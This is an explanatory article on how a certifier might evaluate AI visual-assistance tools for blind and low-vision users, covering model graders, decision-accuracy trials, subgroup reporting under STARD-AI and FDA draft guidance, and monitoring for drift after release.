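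Besides the preference for its own answers that GPT-5.4 showed, Garcia and colleagues list model graders' preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. They warn that any error in the grader carries over into the tool's measured performance. The grader may also misread the same blurred label that the app misread. A list of essential facts written by people reduces that risk, because the grader then only has to compare two pieces of text.

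A certifier can correct the remaining errors on average by having people grade a random subsample. Suppose the model grader accepts 9,100 of the 10,000 answers, or 91%. People then grade 500 of them without seeing its verdicts:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 420 | 40 | 460 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The grader accepted 92% of this subsample and people accepted 86%, so the grader is too generous by 6 points. The correction applies that difference to the full set:

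corrected share = grader's share of all answers + (people's share − grader's share in the subsample)

= 91% + (86% − 92%) = 85%

The result is one point below the people's own 86% because the subsample happened to be slightly easier than the full set.

The correction removes the grader's average bias, but it may not save much work. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.7 points either way, compared with 3.0 for the 500 human grades alone. People could have reached the same precision by grading about 620 answers, so the grader's 10,000 verdicts saved only about 120 human grades. If the grader had disagreed with people on 2% of answers instead of 10%, the interval would have been about 1.4 points either way, and matching it would have taken about 2,400 human grades.

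A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. This grader agreed with people 90% of the time, yet it caught only 30 of the 70 bad answers. In a 2024 proposal to the FDA, Innolitics suggested having engineers and radiologists audit a model grader, with a target of accepting more than 95% of its verdicts. If only 3% of an app's answers were bad, a grader that accepted every answer would meet that target. The certifier should therefore also ask for the grader's sensitivity to bad answers.

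Innolitics also suggests having people label 1,000 reports to train a model to grade the other 9,000. Those 1,000 can't also serve as the subsample for the correction, because the grader will probably agree with people more often on examples it was trained on. A certifier also shouldn't reuse one app's correction for another. If the grader scores long answers too leniently, it will inflate the wordier app's results more.

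A random subsample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 answers leave out a serious danger and the grader accepts all 20. The 500 answers that people check would include one of them on average, with about a 36% chance of including none. For questions about roads, medicines and hot stoves, people should grade every answer.

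## Testing what users do with the output

Grading an app's answers measures only the app. The user needs to open the right pack, and they can ignore a correct warning or catch the app's mistakes. A certifier therefore also needs to measure decision accuracy, the share of cases in which the person using the tool makes the right decision.

### How an accurate tool can leave decisions no better

Suppose a partially sighted user checks every pack with a magnifier and catches 170 of 200 wrong ones, while the app catches 190. Whether the app helps this user depends on how often they accept its wrong answers (over-reliance) and reject its right ones (under-reliance).

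wrong packs caught = 190 × share of correct warnings heeded + 10 × share of wrong all-clears the user catches

| What the user does | Correct warnings heeded | Wrong all-clears caught | Wrong packs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeds every warning and checks all-clears with the magnifier | 190 | 5 | 195 (97.5%) |
| Follows the app every time | 190 | 0 | 190 (95%) |
| Ignores one warning in ten and trusts every all-clear | 171 | 0 | 171 (85.5%) |
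| Ignores one warning in five and trusts every all-clear | 152 | 0 | 152 (76%) |

The app is equally accurate in all four rows, but the user is about as safe in the third row as with the magnifier alone, and less safe in the fourth. A user could reasonably ignore one warning in five, since five in six of the app's warnings at home are false.

### A dental device that brought a gain and a loss

In medicine, reader studies can measure decision accuracy. On dental X-rays, Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist marks dark areas around tooth roots, which can be a sign of infection. The FDA cleared it in September 2023 as an aid for dentists, not a replacement for their judgment.

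According to the company's summary of its study, which Innolitics reproduces, 19 dentists judged 379 X-rays with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. With it, their average sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points, but their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. The study's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, improved by 4.8 points, but that figure alone doesn't show the increase in false alarms.

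About half of the X-rays in the study showed the condition. If only one in ten did, the same changes would mean about 14 more cases found and 64 more false alarms per 1,000 X-rays. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a second look, but not if it leads to unnecessary treatment.

On a separate, larger set of X-rays, the software alone had a specificity of 82.2%. Dentists using the software therefore seem to have raised more false alarms than either unaided dentists or the software alone. They may have kept their own false alarms and added some of the software's. A certifier could not have predicted this from the software's accuracy and a human baseline.

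Accurate software can also fail to improve detection. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software that looks for a bowel blockage in children. The software found 81.7% of cases, while three radiologists found 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. But their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93% with it, so they may have trusted its negative results more than its positive ones.

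### When clinicians get wrong advice

Average results combine cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of the effect of wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, so neither their training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected them. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better on their own.

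People can benefit from a tool that is usually right even if they often follow its wrong advice. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms. But the AI was wrong in only 12% of cases, and using it raised the readers' area under the curve from 0.69 to 0.90.

Under-reliance can do more harm than over-reliance. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 499 cases in which a clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians' final diagnosis was wrong in 16 of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis, and in 71 of the 104 where they rejected it. Urging these clinicians to be more skeptical might well have made their diagnoses less accurate.

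Experience can protect people from accepting wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% when it raised false alarms. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. A blind user can't check the AI's answer against the photograph, so studies of experienced clinicians probably understate how often blind users would accept a wrong answer.

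### High ratings for an app that was often wrong

Makers of consumer apps may offer user ratings as evidence instead. The 2026 diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* shows why a certifier should be wary of such ratings. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, for two weeks in late 2024. They took a photo, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions.

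The app made no errors in 91.8% of its initial descriptions, but its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, it answered only 56.6% fully correctly. It gave false information in response to 122 (22.2%) and abstained on 59 (10.8%). For questions about text, 34.6% of the responses contained false information, including wrong medicine doses.

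Participants nevertheless gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. They typically gave low trust scores when they discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mold, and the app answered no, but a friend nearby could see the mold. Without the friend, the participant might have given that answer a high score.

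The scores do not prove that participants believed the false answers, because participants rated each use as a whole, including the initial description, and asked no questions in about a third of uses. But ratings can reflect only the errors that users notice. If users give 1 to an answer they know is wrong and 5 to every other answer, an app that is wrong 10% of the time averages 4.6 when they notice every error. An app that is wrong 20% of the time gets a higher average, 4.84, if users notice only a fifth of its errors.

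Users may also blame themselves for a tool's errors. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera alignment or lighting. They were more careful when the stakes were high, and one said they would double-check anything involving medicine.

People don't always act on their doubts, so asking about trust after each answer would not solve the problem. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Ratings are better evidence of things users can judge for themselves, such as whether an app is tedious, as when one diary participant said getting information from it felt "like pulling teeth".

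### How blind users find errors

Blind people check an app's answers in several ways. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who regularly used visual assistance apps. Participants tried the apps on things they already knew, felt or shook objects, compared apps, and asked sighted people when accuracy was important. One participant rejected the label "ice cream bar" because the package felt like corn on the cob. Another knew a description of a familiar bar was wrong because it named brands the bar didn't sell.

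These checks work only when an error conflicts with something the user can feel or already knows. One app read "10/01" on a work document as October 1 instead of January 10, and nothing about the answer sounded wrong. Participants also wanted ways to challenge and correct results, but they disagreed about whether confidence ratings would save time or just give them more to listen to.

Interviews can't show how often such checks succeed. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured this with an older kind of app that named one object at a time. Twelve blind and low-vision people used it at home to try to identify 15 grocery items, twice each. After each of the app's answers, they said whether they thought it was right and how sure they were.

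The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught about half of its errors and, on average, each wrongly rejected fewer than one correct answer. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases, compared with 90% when they accepted a right one. They did no better on the second attempt, and eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to spot.

Items that felt alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke, were a particular problem. People might catch even fewer errors in daily life, because this experiment asked them to look for errors. However, they know the groceries they keep at home better than those a researcher gives them, which might help them notice mistakes.

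Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a way to make errors easier to notice. They ran three AI models three times on each of nine difficult images. Fifteen blind participants, some with light perception, looked for unreliable claims in a single description, a list of all nine descriptions of an image, or a combined version that showed where the models' descriptions differed.

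| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The combined version seems useful, and 14 of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations to getting a single description. But nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does, so the fivefold increase in correct flags does not mean people became five times better at finding them. Participants also relied almost entirely on disagreement between descriptions, which would not reveal a mistake that all three models made. The study measured what people flagged but did not measure what they would have done next.

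Users won't always like features that make them more careful. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a study in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance got the least favorable ratings. A maker that designs for high ratings might leave such features out.

### A test of decisions

A certifier could require a trial in which testers insert wrong answers and record what users do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used simulated consultations to study both the benefits of an AI assistant and doctors' over-reliance on it before involving real patients. For the medicine-pack app, the trial could use dummy medicines in participants' homes.

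Testers need to insert errors because the app passes a wrong pack only about once in 1,000 uses, but too many inserted errors would make participants suspicious. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that gave 27 radiologists ten correct AI suggestions to build their trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

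A medicine-pack trial could stay closer to ordinary use. Each participant would handle 60 packs over two weeks, about four a day:

| Pack and answer | In the trial | In 60 ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Right pack, app passes it | 52 | 52.9 |
| Right pack, app flags it | 6 | 5.9 |
| Wrong pack, app flags it | 1 | 1.1 |
| Wrong pack, app passes it | 1 | 0.06 |

Only the last row differs much from home use. The inserted error should copy a mistake the app made in its accuracy study, such as confusing two strengths, because an absurd mistake would be too easy to catch. The false warnings are also needed because people who hear only correct warnings will probably heed more of them than they would at home.

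The main result would be whether the participant opens the pack. Suppose that among 200 participants, 90% open the wrong pack that the app passes and 85% heed its one correct warning. The testers can apply those rates to 10,000 ordinary uses:

wrong packs opened = 10 × 0.90 + 190 × 0.15 = 37.5

That is almost four times the 10 expected from the app's sensitivity, and ignored warnings cause most of them. The certifier could set a limit on this number. It should also randomly assign some participants to use their usual methods instead of the app, to find out whether the app improves decisions.

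Participants should be free to feel the box, try another app or call someone, as they would at home. Many of them must be unable to read the label at all. If most participants can read some labels with a magnifier, the trial will make the app look safer than it is for someone who can't. The trial also needs beginners, whom the diary study lacked.

Recruiting 200 people would be difficult, since the diary study had only 20 participants and the grocery experiment had 12. But a trial that small would leave too much uncertainty. If 12 of 20 participants opened the wrong pack, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

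The diary study protected participants by telling them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. That was sensible with real medicines, but in this trial the warning would change the behavior that testers want to measure. Testers can leave it out if they use dummy packs with harmless contents. Each pack should have a raised mark so that nobody confuses it with real medicine, and testers should tell participants never to swallow the contents. Participants may check less carefully than usual because nothing is at stake, but a small bonus for each correct decision could help offset this.

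Before the trial, testers should tell participants that some answers will be wrong, and afterwards tell them which ones, so that nobody is left with misplaced trust in the app. Dummy labels also protect privacy, which matters because 16.5% of entries in the diary study contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information.

Tests that involve moving around need closer supervision. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind and low-vision people used live video AI indoors and outdoors. Two researchers accompanied each person and stepped in when necessary. Even with researchers present, testers should never insert a false "The road is clear" at a real curb. They could do so on a closed course without moving traffic, although people may take more risks there than on a real street.

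## Reporting results by subgroup and setting

The medicine-pack app's 95% sensitivity is an average over 200 wrong packs. Most of them had labels in the country's main language, and the app did much worse on the rest.

| Label | Wrong packs | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 180 | 174 | 97% | 93–99% |
| Another language | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56–94% |

If these rates hold at home, the app will pass about 7 of every 200 wrong packs for someone whose medicines all have main-language labels, and about 40 of every 200 for someone whose medicines all come from abroad. The average doesn't show this difference because only one wrong pack in ten had a label in another language.

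### What 20 packs can show

The interval for the second group is so wide that the app might be nearly as good on those labels as it is overall, or might be right on only slightly more than half of them. The certifier can be more confident that a gap exists than about its size. If the app were equally good at both kinds of label and its ten misses were spread at random among the 200 packs, four or more would be in the group of 20 only about 1% of the time.

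A good result from 20 packs would not be very reassuring either, because an app with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch at least 18 of the 20 about one time in five.

The certifier has three options. The first is to require the maker to test more packs. Showing that sensitivity is above 90% when it is truly 95% still takes about 240 wrong packs, but now all of them need labels in another language. A random sample would need 2,400 wrong packs to include that many, so testers should seek them out. They must then weight each group by its real share when calculating overall sensitivity. Otherwise, combining 240 such packs, at 80% sensitivity, with the original 180 would make overall sensitivity appear to fall from 95% to 87%, although the app had not changed.

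The certifier could instead restrict the claim to labels in the main language. This takes little time or money, but it leaves out people who may need the app most, such as recent immigrants who can't ask a pharmacist for help in the local language. As with dim light, the app would also have to detect labels outside the claim and give no answer.

The third option is to certify the app for all labels and require the maker to collect more results after release. Users bear the risk in the meantime. That might be acceptable for an app that matches socks, but for medicines it seems better to restrict the claim first and widen it once the maker has tested enough packs.

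### Users, objects and settings

Results can differ with properties of the object, such as the language of its label, and also between users and between settings. Measuring each kind of difference requires a different sample.

| Source of difference | Retinal screening | Medicine-pack app | What testers need more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Experienced and novice photographers | People with a hand tremor, first-time users | Users |
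| People or objects perceived | Patients' ages, severity of disease | Label language, worn boxes, look-alike strengths | Patients or packs |
| Settings | Clinic, camera brand | Phone model, room light | Clinics, phones or rooms |

If ten users with a tremor each test 30 packs, the 300 results come from only ten people, so testers should recruit more such users.

The remedies also differ. A user can turn on a light but can't steady a shaking hand at will or change the language printed on a box.

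The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices is a useful starting point. It recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, clinical site and equipment, and by user skill where relevant. It also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For the medicine-pack app, testers could add subgroups where blind users and pharmacists expect errors, and any where a mistake could be especially harmful.

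Evaluators should define each group before the test and, where possible, by the likely cause of the errors. Label language is a better category than the user's nationality, because the app reads the label. If the maker can draw the boundaries afterwards, it can hide a bad result. Suppose the app caught 97 of 100 wrong packs with unusual typefaces but only 16 of the 20 in another language. Merging them into an "unusual labels" group would give a sensitivity of 94% and hide the 80% sensitivity for packs in another language.

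The results for each group should include specificity as well as sensitivity. The FDA draft warns that models can learn accidental features of their training data, such as the ruler that appears in some photographs of melanoma. If most of the other-language packs in the app's training data were wrong packs, the app might learn to flag any label in another language. It would then catch nearly every wrong pack in that group but also reject most of the right ones.

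Testers can't examine every combination of groups. The test included 40 packs of the right medicine in the wrong strength. If one in ten of those had a label in another language, only four packs would have both problems. A certifier who considers that combination dangerous has to ask for it to be tested specifically.

### Many groups, many chances to be wrong

The more subgroups testers examine, the more likely they are to find a gap by chance. If they compared 20 unrelated subgroups with everyone else, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the app worked equally well in all of them.

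A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. The language gap, with a p-value of about 1%, would no longer count as significant. This standard is sensible for a maker who wants to advertise that its app is especially good for some group, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to ignore a possible danger. When an unplanned comparison suggests a problem, testers can collect new packs and retest that one question.

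The certifier can choose groups in advance and set a minimum that an app must meet in every one. Adding groups then doesn't make it easier for a bad app to pass, so the threshold needs no correction. But a good app becomes more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of five groups and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all five is only 33%. Raising the chance in each group to 95% raises the overall chance to 77%, but requires many more packs. The certifier should therefore set minimums for only a few groups where errors could do serious harm.

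### Equal error rates and a lesson from pulse oximeters

Predictive value depends on prevalence, so the same answer can be more trustworthy for one group than another even when sensitivity and specificity are equal. Suppose 2% of the packs are wrong for people who live alone and 10% for people who share a medicine cabinet. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, a warning is right 16% of the time for the first group and 51% for the second. About 1 in 880 all-clears is wrong for the first group and 1 in 160 for the second.

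If an imperfect tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different prevalence, its predictive values must differ between them, and no adjustment can fully remove this difference. Testers should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates for each group, along with the prevalence they expect there.

Pulse oximeters show how long a subgroup problem can last in a conventional device. These clips estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on hospital patients whose oximeters showed 92–96%, a fairly reassuring range. Blood tests taken at about the same time showed that oxygen was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Pooling the readings would have given about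 5%, because most came from white patients.

These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in how common low oxygen was in the two groups. Prevalence is unlikely to explain all of it, because laboratory studies had found as early as 2005 that oximeters overestimated low oxygen levels in people with dark skin. Race is also only a rough proxy for skin tone, which is what affects the oximeter's light.

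The approval tests could easily miss the problem. The FDA's 2013 guidance used a single error figure pooled across all participants to measure accuracy. It allowed studies with as few as ten people, only two of whom needed to have dark skin. In January 2025, the agency proposed testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

### How much poor photographs matter

Standard tests of AI vision models can hide differences between settings when they include few difficult ones. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that researchers who wanted to test models as visual aids found that existing tests mostly used clear pictures taken by sighted people, often with questions in English.

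*It's trained by non-disabled people* instead used 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. Researchers counted a description as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. All four models have since been superseded. The table gives results for three of them, with a selection of the faults.

| Photograph | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
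| No fault | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| Rotated | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 34.5% |
| Badly framed | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 49.6% |
| Blurred | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 51.7% |
| Blurred and rotated | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 18.7% |
| All photographs | 1,859 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 56.0% |

GPT-4.1's overall score of 84% depends on the mix of photographs, about 61% of which had a fault. If nine in ten had been without faults, the same model would have scored 96%. A maker could therefore gain 12 percentage points just by choosing clearer photographs. The ranking of models may also change with the setting. Gemini did better than GPT-4.1 on photographs that were both blurred and rotated, although there were only 75 of these, too few to be sure.

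The study shows how results from small groups can mislead. It reports that three models were less accurate when a product had both a curved label and a large panel of text, such as the back of a can. Each model's accuracy on good photographs of these products fell to 77.8%, but that is only seven out of nine photographs, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 97%. On the 40 faulty photographs of such products, accuracy was within five percentage points of the results for products with neither feature.

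Real performance may be worse than these figures. The researchers left out photographs in which they could not verify the product, and they started with pictures that most human labelers could describe. They cite an earlier study in which blind people took 265 photographs of medicine packages and only 46% were legible. An app should ask for a new picture when a photograph is illegible, so a certifier needs to keep illegible photographs in the test and count how often the app asks.

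Poor photographs are too common for a maker to reasonably exclude. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people for the same study, about two-thirds of those who answered said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. More than 45% of participants said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label.

### Other languages and Braille

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. They translated 500 of the questions and reference answers into 34 other languages.

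PaliGemma had the best English score, 75.6%, but scored only 16.9% across the other languages. Qwen2-VL did best in those languages, with 44.9%, and scored 61.9% in English. A certifier who looked only at the English results would have chosen the model that did worst in the other languages. PaliGemma had trained on data from the same collection, which may have raised its English score. It also often answered in English when asked in another language, and while some users could have understood those answers, many could not.

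The models did about equally badly in widely used languages and in those with little text online, so testing one major language besides English would not have identified a safe group. But the translation changed only the questions and answers, not the photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model reads a label in another language, which the medicine-pack app has to do. A certifier would need to vary the label's language and the user's language separately.

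Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked eight models to transcribe images of English sentences in Braille. Qwen2-VL scored an average of 73.8 out of 100 on a measure of matching text, while none of the others reached 10. Additional training raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to about 86. But the Braille was computer-generated, and raised dots on a real box could be harder to read because they are visible mainly through their shadows.

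Newer models may do much better on all of these tasks, but a certifier can't infer that from a higher average score, because the test items behind the average may include no Braille and very little text in other languages.

### A navigation score that hid the stairs

In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that runs entirely on a phone's processor and describes surroundings to people with low vision. They reported how often each kind of navigation information appeared in 458 of its descriptions.

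| Information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 77% | 96% |
| Directions | 29% | 100% |
| Distances | 45% | 100% |
| Moving hazards | 16% | 66% |
| Step changes, such as stairs and curbs | 4% | 5% |
| Average | 34% | 73% |

The average more than doubled while coverage of step changes barely moved. For someone walking alone, locating furniture correctly does not make up for failing to mention a staircase. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of stairs, curbs and other level changes in the training data.

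The 5% comes from a keyword search, and the results don't include how many scenes contained a step, so we can't tell from it what share of stairs the model missed. The 100% for distances also comes from a keyword search and doesn't show that the distances were right. In the sample descriptions, nearly everything is "approximately 1 meter ahead". A certifier would need to stage scenes with and without steps and calculate sensitivity and specificity for steps alone.

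Hardware also affects what the tool can do. A description took 27 seconds on a mid-range phone and 1.7 seconds on a server with a graphics processor. On that phone, even a correct warning about a moving car would arrive far too late. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate by independently. Sighted raters gave it 4.1 out of 5 overall, but 3.5 for the accuracy of its warnings.

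### What STARD-AI adds

Readers can spot such gaps only if researchers describe their data. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* contains the 2015 standard for diagnostic accuracy studies. The AI version, published by Sounderajah and colleagues in September 2025 after a process involving more than 240 experts and other stakeholders, has 18 new or modified items. These are the ones that bear most directly on subgroups, settings and data:

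| STARD-AI item | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Eligibility criteria | Separate inclusion and exclusion criteria, for participants and for data |
| 11 | No separate item | Whether the data came from routine use, the study itself or an open repository |
| 12 | No separate item | Who labeled the data, with what experience and in what context |
| 13 | No separate item | Make and model of the equipment, and software versions |
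| 14 | No separate item | How researchers captured and processed the data |
| 15b | No separate item | How they trained and tested the tool, with sample sizes |
| 15d | No separate item | The intended user and the expertise required |
| 23 | No separate item | Analysis of errors, bias and fairness, "if undertaken" |
| 25 | Participants' demographic and clinical characteristics | The same plus technical characteristics, for training, validation and test data |
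| 28 | No separate item | Whether the target condition is distributed as expected in intended use |
| 29 | No separate item | How any external test data differ from the other data |
| 35 | No separate item | Ethical considerations, including fairness |
| 40 | No separate item | Access to data and code, and whether outputs are stored and auditable |

For the medicine-pack app, the testers' response to item 7 would show whether they had thrown out blurred photographs, and item 13 would require them to name the phones they used. Their response to item 25 should show that only 20 wrong packs had labels in another language, if they treat language as a relevant characteristic.

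The item closest to subgroup results is the same in both versions. Researchers should report "any analyses of variability in diagnostic accuracy" and whether they planned them in advance, so a team that ran no such analysis has nothing to report under this item.

Item 23 has the same weakness. One team left it blank in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, along with the items on intended sample size and the availability of data and code. The team may have done no bias assessment, which the wording of item 23 permits.

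A reporting guideline also can't ensure that a group is large enough or set a minimum score for it. It doesn't apply to a maker who never publishes a study, and nobody checks the entries against the raw data unless a journal or regulator chooses to. A certifier has more power because it can withhold the certificate. It could adopt the checklist but delete "if undertaken", and require a table of results for each group it had named beforehand.

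### The FDA draft, model cards and what makers publish

The FDA draft goes further than STARD-AI by asking for subgroup results directly. It recommends that a device's labeling explain performance across important subgroups, with confidence intervals for all performance estimates. If a device can operate at several thresholds, the maker should provide subgroup results for each one. If demographic information is missing, the maker should explain why it is missing and how the resulting risk has been controlled.

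The draft calls for enough cases to support a statistical conclusion only for groups the maker specifically claims to cover. For other groups, it accepts "reasonable numbers". This is practical, since a maker can't run a full trial for every combination of age, race and camera, but it requires less evidence for a broad claim than for a precise one. An app certified for "medicine packs" will be used on packs in many languages, whether or not its maker mentions them. Where an error could cause serious harm, a certifier should treat a broad claim as covering each major group and require enough cases in each to support a statistical conclusion.

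The FDA says that poor performance in a subgroup may narrow the population for which a device is intended. It also warns that disclosing a significant risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control that risk. For example, telling users that the app misses one in five wrong packs labelled in another language would not make the app safe for them.

One way to publish the results is a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. The FDA draft includes a sample card but does not require one. For the medicine-pack app, the card should give the number of packs behind each percentage, because "80%" could come from 20 packs or 2,000. It should also list groups that nobody tested.

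Makers have published few subgroup results so far. Of the 692 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 1995 to 2023, only 3.6% had public summaries that reported participants' race or ethnicity, so at most that share could have included results by race. The summaries for 81.6% of the devices left out participants' ages. These figures predate the 2025 draft, and makers may have given the FDA subgroup results that it did not publish.

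Even a complete card helps a blind user only if a screen reader can present it clearly, and few people will consult it while holding a box of tablets. The FDA draft recommends giving users information when they need it, through the product as well as its labeling. The medicine-pack app could say, "This label is in a language I can't check reliably," and give no verdict on the pack.

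## Monitoring the tool after release

Suppose the medicine-pack app earns its certificate with a sensitivity of 95%. A year later it may catch fewer wrong packs, even if its maker has not changed the software. This kind of change in a tool's performance after release is called drift.

After release, the inputs may change, for example when a drug company redesigns its boxes or people buy phones with different cameras. The users may change too, if the app first attracts confident phone owners and later reaches beginners who frame packs badly. Habits can also change, for example if users who trust the app stop labeling their medicines and pick up the wrong pack more often.

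Software can change abruptly. A maker may alter its own model or prompts, or it may rent a model that another company updates on its own schedule. Hall Render notes that a rented model may affect when a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If an update made refusals less frequent, the medicine-pack app could start guessing at labels it used to decline.

It is hard to say how common drift is. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but cautions that this does not predict how many pathology tools will decline.

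### Why complaints miss the worst errors

Testers know which packs are wrong because they chose them, but nobody keeps such a record when the tool is used at home. Right answers are also scarce in hospitals, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies as a central difficulty. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, radiologists often resist checking AI results as they work, so hospitals use the final radiology report as a stand-in for the right answer. There is no equivalent report for a box of tablets at home.

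Complaints can't fill the gap because, like ratings, they reflect only the errors that users notice. For every 10,000 packs checked, the app raises 980 false alarms and passes 10 wrong packs. Suppose users discover about one in five of the false alarms, perhaps because a visitor reads the label, and about one in ten of the wrong packs. If they report 5% of the errors they discover, the maker receives about 200 complaints about false alarms and one about a missed wrong pack for every 200,000 packs checked.

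Complaints can fall while the app becomes more dangerous. If an update halved the false alarms but cut sensitivity to 80%, the maker would get about half as many complaints, but the app would pass 40 wrong packs instead of 10.

Asking readers to rate every AI output helps only a little. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that lets readers rate any AI output when they review it. Over 13 weeks, readers rated 14.9% of the reports, and 78% of those ratings were positive. The ratings don't show whether the other 85% of reports were as good.

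### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a fixed test | Changes in the software, including a rented model | Effects of new packaging, phones and users |
| Expert review of a random sample | Changes in the overall error rate, whatever the cause | Rare errors, and facts that the photograph doesn't show |
| Watching inputs and abstentions | Sudden changes, often within days | Wrong answers to ordinary-looking photographs |
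| Incident reports | Injuries and unexpected kinds of error | Errors that nobody notices, and how often errors happen |

A fixed test, such as a set of pack photographs or the competency exam, is the best check on an update because only the software changes. The maker can run it before any user gets the new version. Testers should compare the answers case by case, since an update might fix ten old errors and introduce ten new ones without changing the score.

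Expert review covers real use, but reviewers see only the photograph, so they can't tell when someone has put the wrong tablets in the right box. They also need users' permission to look at their photographs, and people who refuse may use the app differently. Expert review is most valuable where no professional sees the tool's answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has classified as normal, because the usual audits end when radiologists stop reporting those images.

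Monitoring inputs and abstentions doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the share of packs the app can't read jumps from 10% to 15% overnight, something has changed. A fall in abstentions also deserves attention, because the app may have started guessing.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff plot each algorithm's weekly run count against limits based on earlier data. One algorithm's count dropped to zero because someone had changed the description that routed scans to it. Another count jumped because a new user was clicking on the wrong tool's results. Both discoveries were useful, but neither involved a wrong answer by the AI, and counting runs would not have revealed one.

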